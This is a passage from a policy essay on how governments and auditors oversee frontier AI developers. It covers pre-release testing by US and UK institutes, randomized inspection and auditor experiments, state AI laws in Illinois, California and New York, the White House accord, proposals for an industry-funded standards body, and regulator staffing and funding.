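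This weakens the view that public testers are the independent ones. A government may want its AI industry to succeed, and it may have quarrels with particular companies. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, which should make it harder to set aside. Requiring the findings to be published, with redactions where necessary, would be even more useful, because a minister or president who ignores a published warning has to defend that choice.

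*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) also objects that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. I think this is slightly too strong. AISI's tests have helped companies find weaknesses without any threat of punishment, though this works only while the companies want the help.

### When a developer doesn't submit its model

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited group of approved users without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's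 *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Anthropic's reasons are less clear. In its launch announcement, the company said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This doesn't explain why a British government tester that had access to its earlier models did not get this one. The company declined to comment to the Financial Times. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the newspaper's story, some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation.

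The suspicion looked more plausible later that month. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) repeats a senior US official's remark that this was the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps US testers had already finished with Astra, or perhaps the policy was looser than the official suggested. Neither explanation would show that the request covered Mythos 5.1.

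By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to the Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested a later version of Astra before its public release. The British government also promised AISI another £120 million that month, although a larger budget wouldn't have given it access to Mythos 5.1.

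The obvious remedy is a legal right to test. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that AISI should have a statutory basis, Mondaq reports, and a Bloomberg columnist argued in Mint that a government tester would offer a clearer route from testing to enforcement. Britain could, for example, forbid companies to sell a frontier model there until AISI had examined it. But this rule would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to British customers. Britain would still have needed cooperation from the company or the US government to test it.

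Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government is much better placed than the British government to insist on access. CAISI's weakness therefore matters more than AISI's. A British institute with full legal powers might still miss a model that its developer keeps in the United States, including one used only inside the company.

### What happened when regulators inspected more

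There are too few frontier developers for a good experiment on whether inspection makes them safer. The nearest evidence comes from industries with hundreds or thousands of sites, where researchers could compare sites that received extra inspections with sites that didn't.

Ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are misleading because inspectors tend to visit the worst places. A factory with frequent inspections may have more accidents than its neighbours even if every visit helps. California's workplace-safety regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

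Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. An inspection can prompt an employer to keep fuller logs, which would make a workplace look more dangerous just as it was becoming safer. AI regulators should expect something similar, since a rise in incident reports after inspections begin may only mean that companies have started reporting properly.

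A larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a less encouraging result. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a trial involving 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, but had to assign the extra visits at random too, instead of sending inspectors where it thought best. Compliance with the pollution limits improved only slightly.

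The added visits seem to have had little effect because the regulator already knew which plants to inspect. Its inspectors concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, some of which might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra random visits found fewer of them. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the small effect of the added visits.

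The results are compatible because the California study measured what a random visit achieved at workplaces in dangerous industries, whereas the Gujarat trial added random visits to a system that already sent inspectors to the most likely offenders. State AI offices have no comparable inspection programme yet, so their first few visits could achieve more than the extra ones in Gujarat did. After that, I expect knowing which models and claims to examine would help more than increasing the number of visits.

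But if a regulator inspects only the most likely offenders, companies that know they will never be inspected have little reason to report their own incidents. A regulator with hundreds of factories to watch has to divide its visits between the most likely offenders and the rest, so that every factory faces some risk of inspection. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an AI office could visit each one every year and use its judgement to decide what to examine. It could start with the developers' own filings, for instance by asking to rerun a test whose result looked surprisingly good.

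Neither experiment provides much evidence about testing by invitation. The inspectors in California and Gujarat had a legal right to enter, and their agencies could penalise violations they found. They were also checking for problems that existing rules covered, such as unguarded machinery or excess smoke. An AI inspector who finds that a developer's safeguards are poor may have no standard to judge them against except the developer's own.

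## The case for outside auditors and an industry-funded body

A private auditor would face the same shortage of standards as a government inspector, but it could recruit staff more easily. Few people know how to test frontier models, and a public office usually has to compete with developers for them while paying on a fixed scale. An audit firm can match the developers' salaries, hire quickly when work comes in and pass the cost on to its clients.

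The state then has less work to do itself. If five developers each released four models a year, an office that examined every model would have to do 20 examinations a year. If three audit firms did that work, the office could supervise the firms and repeat perhaps four of the examinations. It would still need people skilled enough to do those four, but far fewer of them. The auditors would also see how several developers handle the same problem, so they might recognize poor practice sooner than an office that mostly reads reports.

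The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that audits can uncover a flaw in a company's procedures before it causes harm. If something does go wrong, the audit could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The institute also likes that companies could choose auditors who need no government licence, the feature that worries critics most.

People who disagree about much else support outside checks on AI developers. In September 2026 the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with third parties to verify it, as reported in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Later that month six technology companies promised the White House they would use outside auditors. It is harder to settle what the auditors should examine and whom they should answer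 to.

### Checking the promise or checking the model

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework or whether its model is safe, and a developer could pass the first kind of audit with a dangerous model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model solves half of a set of biology problems, and its newest model solves 45 percent. An auditor checking compliance would confirm the score from the records and report that the developer had kept its promise. An auditor checking safety would ask why the threshold is set at half, whether the model would have scored higher with more attempts, and what a malicious user could do with a model that solves 45 percent.

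Compliance audits can still reveal that a company skipped a test or misreported a score. Much of the work is comparing documents, so it requires fewer hard-to-find experts.

Illinois requires compliance audits. From 2028, SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has met its duties on its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty. Because the Illinois law obliges the developer to follow its framework, the auditor has to look at what the company did as well as what it wrote. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority, but does not have to assess whether the framework's danger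 thresholds are sensible.

The audit in the Illinois law covers only the section on frameworks and disclosures, not the separate section on reporting critical safety incidents. An auditor would look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, since the framework has to describe that, but the law does not require the auditor to search for incidents the company failed to report. Yet Illinois would accept a federal scheme in place of its own only if that scheme's audits also covered incident reporting.

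The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety, but no official approves the choice. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

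The completed report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. If either office asks to see the report, it is still entitled only to a redacted version. If the developer can justify withholding details as trade secrets or security risks, officials could therefore learn that it had departed from its framework but not exactly how.

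California has written rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes these as auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. A developer that wants an audit chooses the organization and may pay it market rates, but the fee does not depend on the result.

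The risk of lawsuits gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the developer was audited to a standard identified under SB 813, although the audit doesn't decide the case. This could encourage honest checking, but it could also tempt a developer to look for the auditor most likely to give it a clean report.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments "in accordance with an advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law defines an audit only as a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The designated organizations must know how to assess risk and can do so for a willing client, but the state has not defined a safety audit for them to carry out. Their yearly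 reports to the agency and the legislature cover their own methods, governance and funding, but not their findings at any company.

SB 813's companion law, AB 1405, sets basic rules for auditors. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a public state register may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization that supported both bills, called them complementary.

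AB 1405 became weaker on one point as it went through the legislature. An early version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client afterward therefore has a reason to audit it leniently.

Even a register costs money. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency estimated that running a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The state may still spend much less by leaving audits to private firms than by doing them itself, but it needs staff to supervise the firms.

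### National promises

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

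Checking whether a company's controls work as intended goes somewhat further than checking paperwork. The controls are supposed to stop models from, for example, hacking into systems in unintended ways, so an auditor could reasonably try to get past them. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a control can work as designed and still be too weak.

The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. None of the accord's four clauses requires the company to show the findings to the government or the public. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to meet and develop standards together.

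The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks its public promise. But it asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires, and whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. It also worries about new developers, since a company that never signed the accord has made no promise for the commission to enforce.

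Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match it. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen and might see unreleased models, whereas an auditor who comes once a year has to reconstruct much of this from the company's records.

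Daily contact could also make evaluators sympathetic to the people they check, and either company can withdraw its promise because no law requires it. Evaluators would raise the chance of detecting a hidden incident if they could warn a regulator without the company's permission. If they could speak only to management, they would mostly help the company find its own mistakes.

In July, Amodei went beyond evaluators and asked for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Some critics thought his company's lobbying was inconsistent with that request. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators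 who check their models. Critics also doubted that the government would ever meet the draft's conditions for blocking a model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

### One body for the whole industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokerages. The brokerages fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a frontier model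 might have to pass it before release.

Only this proposal would, by design, examine each new model's capabilities. The thresholds also depend on what a model can do, so the body would not have to guess from the computing power used to train it. But a review tied to release would miss a model that a company keeps for its own staff, whereas the annual Illinois audit at least covers how a developer handles the risk from such models.

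The body would become independent only slowly. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post, quotes Hassabis as writing that the funding would "likely mostly come from industry". The early tests would be written in consultation with the developers, and the body would only "eventually" create tests that it kept secret from them. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them. Hassabis wants independent technical experts on the board, but the post argues that companies which fund the body and help write its tests would still have a lot of influence.

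Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that support was building. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake. At the start of December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the proposed body among ideas under discussion.

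| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Compliance with the framework and disclosure duties | Developer; state and public get redacted copies |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | Controls needed to comply with state law | Developer |
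| White House accord | Company | Presumably the company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Committee of the company's board |
| Hassabis's proposal | No choice: one body reviews every developer | Mostly the industry | The model itself, before release | The standards body |

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Critics object that auditors please whoever pays them. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor thinks a critical report would create a 50 percent chance of losing the client. A critical report would then cost the auditor an average of $1 million in next year's fees. If the state rechecks one audit in five and always spots a false one, the penalty for a false report has to be at least $5 million to outweigh that loss.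 If somebody other than the developer chooses the auditor, a critical report doesn't lose the auditor any business, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also ran the inspection trial. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire private firms to audit their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

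The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams remeasured pollution at a random selection of plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The drop in pollution matters as much as the auditors' honesty, because it suggests the plants expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

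The result is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can ruin audits and that better incentives can repair them. It is weaker evidence about any single reform, since the plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together. Rechecks alone might have achieved most of the improvement, or they might have achieved little while plants still chose their auditors.

Some findings of AI audits are also harder to recheck than smoke measurements, such as a judgement that a company's managers have enough authority or that its staff would notice if someone stole a copy of a model. Safety tests are easier to recheck because someone with access to the model can rerun them, much as a second team with the right equipment can measure a chimney again. A regulator that wanted to copy Gujarat would therefore do best to start with numerical claims.

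None of the AI designs has all the features of the experiment. Illinois has none of them, because the developer chooses and directly pays the auditor, and the law sets up no programme of rechecks. California's agency can investigate, suspend or remove auditors, which gives them something to lose, but it has no duty to repeat a sample of their work. The White House accord has no outside party to assign auditors or check them. Hassabis's body comes closest, since a developer couldn't choose a more lenient reviewer and the industry as a whole would fund it. But nobody in his outline repeats the body's tests, and the companies might still pressure it together.

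Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat design by building on its current law. The state already collects a share of its running costs from each large developer, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It would need to amend the law so that the state, rather than the developer, chooses the auditor. Developers would probably object that an auditor they did not choose could leak their secrets. But the law already lets them keep documents on their premises and restrict copying, and those precautions would work just as well with a state-chosen auditor.

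Random assignment would be harder to arrange for frontier models. Gujarat had many plants and a market of auditors to choose from, but few evaluators are qualified to assess a frontier model, and some of them may have worked for the developers or hope to. If only three firms can do the job and one has a conflict, the state has two to choose from. Private firms can pay enough to attract more experts, as their supporters argue, but if they hire those experts from public testing bodies, the state may lose the people it needs to check the audits.

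### FINRA's record

FINRA shows that an industry can pay for oversight on a large scale. Tech Trenches reports that FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms. Fines came to another $66 million. An AI body would need much less, but few legislatures would give a new AI office even a tenth of FINRA's revenue.

FINRA's public records have made misconduct by financial advisers visible to researchers and customers, but they have not kept many repeat offenders out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to study American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of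 those found another job in the industry within a year.

The legal scholar Andrew Tuch studied investment bankers, who are at the more powerful end of the industry. He read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 investment bankers among those sanctioned, Tech Trenches reports. None of the 18 had been punished for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of shares. Tuch judged the bankers' self-regulation a failure, though the lack of punishments could also mean that few of them broke the rules. An industry-funded AI body could fail in the same way, because it would oversee some of the most powerful companies in the world and very little else.

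Neither study compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so neither shows whether the private structure is to blame. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue more convincingly that FINRA works at all only because of the government behind it. It enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and the SEC oversees and approves its work. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but not a substitute for one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help, and expects a similar body for AI without such help to do worse.

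Hassabis wants federal oversight of his proposed body, so the comparison with FINRA fits his proposal better than it fits the White House accord. But there is still no federal frontier safety law for the body to enforce. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can withstand a dispute with any one of them. If a handful of developers paid most of an AI body's budget, losing one could force it to cut staff. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but Congress would have to pass a law to impose one.

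## Whether short staffing is why regulators rely on developers

Regulators' offices are small, but short staffing only partly explains why they rely on developers. Even a large staff couldn't collect some kinds of information without the company's help, and legislators removed several checks on developers for reasons that had little to do with hiring. More funding, such as New York's law provides by making large developers pay for their own supervision, would therefore probably solve only part of the problem.

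### How many people the offices have

The AI Office has far more people working on AI than the offices that receive filings in California and New York, though most of them don't supervise frontier models. In mid-2026 the Commission put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. That August, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported a total of about 145 and AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that only about 35 people supervised the most powerful models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a third figure, 71.

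These numbers are compatible. The 71 people work in two units, one for safety and one for regulation and compliance, so the compliance unit must have about 30. Touzet's estimate is slightly below the size of the safety unit, perhaps because he left out people there who do other work. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027, which would bring their total staff to about 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 people.

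California has assigned far fewer people to its law. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed three posts and slightly more money for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The agency has 1,914 posts in all.

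California's Department of Justice, which receives whistleblower reports under SB 53 and can take developers to court, requested eight posts. The state's Department of Technology requested one, plus $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, according to an April agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026). At the end of May, the committee listed the Cal OES and Justice requests for approval without changes. The three requests total 11 posts, with only two at Cal OES, which receives the incident reports.

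New York's first full-time hire for DIGIT was Marc Gilman, previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company. The governor announced his appointment as deputy director on September 21, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, covering both staff and computer systems, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and officials had not said how large the office would become. At the rate of about $309,000 a post in Cal OES's request, $10.4 million would pay for about 33 people, or fewer after DIGIT buys its computer systems.

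The two public testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, have more people. In July 2026, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much funding, a little under $90 million (about £65 million), and more than three times as many staff. If AISI still had around 250 people, as it did in August 2025, CAISI had at most about 80.

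| Office | Date | Total staff | Staff on frontier models or the frontier law | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Mid-2026; funding reported in 2025 | 140 to 145 | Over 40 in the safety unit; 71 with the compliance unit | €46.5 million | Agence Europe; Dagens PS; Politis; Transformer |
| UK AISI | Staff, August 2025; funding, July 2026 | About 250 | About 90 technical staff | About £65 million a year, calculated from CAISI's funding | Transformer |
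| CAISI | July 2026 | About 80 at most, calculated from AISI's staff | No separate figure | About $15 million for the year | Transformer |
| DIGIT | September 2026 | One full-time hire, plus existing department staff | The same | $10.4 million for the RAISE Act | WRFA; Finance.ua |
| Cal OES | Proposed for 2026–27 | 1,914 posts | 2 posts | $618,000 for SB 53 | California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee |
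| California Department of Justice | Proposed for 2026–27 | 6,093 posts | 8 posts | $2.2 million for SB 53 | California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee |
| California Department of Technology | Proposed for 2026–27 | Not given | 1 post | $360,000 once, plus the cost of the post | California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee |

Each office also gets some help from outside. A panel of 60 independent scientists and the EU's cybersecurity agency support the AI Office. In New York, people elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were working on the RAISE Act before Gilman arrived, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review. The research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review frameworks has $55 million in donations and capital, The Paypers reports. That is about five times the RAISE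 Act's budget, though the centre also has a lot of other work to do.

### Why hiring is slow

Transformer reported that in the autumn of 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. By the following summer, it had grown by only 15 or 20. Some recruits may have replaced people who left, but the office was still well short of its planned size.

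Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. The office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, which are worth more than they look because EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The EU's rigid pay scales give managers little room to offer more to a candidate they particularly want.

The hiring procedure also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By the summer of 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

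Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small. Many in that pool move to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

UK AISI has had fewer of these problems. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025. AISI presumably can't match the companies' best offers either, so a public body can build a strong team without paying as much as OpenAI. The EU could probably hire faster without changing its pay scales if it shortened its hiring procedure and accepted more nationalities.

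State offices may face a different problem, because they have so few posts to fill. A two-person team can't have separate specialists in biological weapons, cybersecurity and how models evade oversight. Even two excellent generalists might have to ask the developer to explain much of what they read.

### What the shortage explains

A handful of staff can read what developers submit. If five large developers each sent Cal OES a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, it would receive 20 summaries a year, plus any incident reports. Two people could read these carefully, but they would struggle to also rerun a developer's tests or spend weeks going through its logs. The stated purpose of the two posts in the budget request is to set up the channels for submitting incident reports and summaries.

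The single manager at California's Department of Technology has a longer list of duties. The department has to assess the technical and social risks that frontier models pose to the state, follow federal and international standards, consult academics, companies and civil society, and write a yearly report to the legislature. The manager will also be the main contact for three other parts of state government. Even with consultants, the manager will have to get much of the technical evidence from documents developers publish.

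Short staffing is therefore a good explanation for why officials check so little of what they receive, but a weaker one for why legislators chose a reporting system. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, six months before the budget year that would fund the Cal OES posts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, nine months before she announced DIGIT's first full-time hire. Legislators in these states were not responding to an existing AI office that had tried to inspect developers and had too few inspectors.

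Lawmakers could still have expected a shortage and designed the laws around it. In California, though, they had no official estimate of what Cal OES would need. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General instead of Cal OES. The administration later explained that late amendments had kept the cost to Cal OES out of the legislature's fiscal analysis. Because there was no official estimate of the need, a staffing shortage is unlikely to have been the main reason for the law's design.

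The evidence for political bargaining is clearer. *SB 53* (2025), published in September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed changes that legislators had made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to update by regulation which developers the law covers, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

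A shortage of officials could explain raising the revenue threshold, since a higher threshold leaves fewer companies to supervise. It doesn't explain dropping the audits or removing contractors' protections. Outside auditors would have done work that the state had no staff to do, and protected contractors might have told the state about hidden incidents for free.

Because the penalty is smaller, California also has to detect concealment more often to get the same deterrence. A 10 percent chance of detection now deters concealment only as much as a 1 percent chance would have with a $10 million fine. Unless the state can get many more tips from employees and outside researchers, it would need more enforcement staff to do far more inspections.

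New York made a similar bargain, but its legislators secured a new oversight office. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she agreed on with legislative leaders lowered the penalties and created the office, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. They cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, leaving a limit of $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The office, DIGIT, can also write rules to carry out the law, whereas Cal OES has no such general power.

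California had already rejected a more ambitious arrangement in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models to help issue safety guidance and set auditing standards. He may not have objected to the board itself, since the bill's critics had many other complaints. But the veto left California without a specialist body, and a year later the legislature assigned the reports to an emergency agency.

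In Washington, the staff shortage is itself partly a political choice, because Congress would not pay for more experts at CAISI. A draft bill would have authorized $100 million for CAISI, more than six times its funding for the year. Lawmakers tried to move closer to that sum through the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer. White House officials also largely sidelined the experts CAISI did have, so extra staff might not have given it much more influence.

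### What would happen if the staff doubled

If short staffing is the main reason regulators rely on developers, doubling every office's staff without lowering its standards should roughly double the checking officials do. An office that had time to rerun one developer's tests each year could rerun two, and could follow up more of the odd results it found. Developers would still file their reports, but officials would have to take less of them on trust.

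This is most likely in Brussels, because the AI Office can now require access to documents and models, so new evaluators there should have material to work on. If the safety unit grew from 40 people to 80, it could assign a small team to each major provider and still have specialists who worked across all of them.

If the main problem is that only the developer has the information, doubling the staff would do much less. Officials would understand the filings better and ask sharper questions, but they would find few more unreported incidents, because the evidence would still be in company logs they couldn't open. UK AISI has about as many people as a public testing body could reasonably hope for, and it still did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

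Legal rights can help officials get more of this information without new hires. Before August 2026, a European body could generally examine a frontier model only if the developer invited it to. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The AI Office's new powers gave its existing staff a way to get evidence that a company would rather not share.

Political choices also limit what extra staff could do. Four people at Cal OES could read the filings more closely than two, but they still could not reject a vague framework or order an audit. If they found a false statement, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of no more than $1 million for it. Unless the legislature changed the law, the extra staff could do little more than give better advice. Doubling DIGIT's staff should achieve more, because DIGIT could use what it learned from one round of filings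 to write rules for the next.

These explanations overlap because a right of access is of little use without staff who can run tests, and vice versa. An office that lacks both could double its staff, see hardly any improvement because it still has no access, and wrongly conclude that staffing never mattered.

The AI Office will provide a partial test in 2027. If it fills the 40 posts it expects, its two enforcement units will grow by more than half. If it then evaluates more models and asks more follow-up questions, that would suggest that short staffing had limited its work, although some of the increase could come from powers it had only just begun to use. If the office grows but rarely uses those powers, politics would be a more likely explanation. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as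 an attack on American commercial interests.

### Making developers pay for their own supervision

New York addresses a shortage of money by charging developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing its disclosure statement and paying its share. If it doesn't pay, the state can recover the money and impose a penalty.

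The Department of Financial Services already charges cryptocurrency companies this way. Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies* describes quarterly bills based on the estimated annual budget of the unit that supervises them, followed by a final bill based on what the unit actually spent. DIGIT could use the same method. With a budget of $10.4 million and five developers paying equal shares, each would owe $520,000 a quarter, or about $2.1 million a year. If the office spent $11.4 million, each would owe another $200,000. Even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $2.1 million would be about 0.4 percent of revenue.

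The shares need not be equal, since the assessment clause doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. Charging by revenue would be easy to administer, and smaller companies would pay less. Charging by the work each developer causes would be fairer in one sense, but it could discourage companies from reporting incidents, because a report could raise their bill. DIGIT would do better not to let incident reports affect what a company pays.

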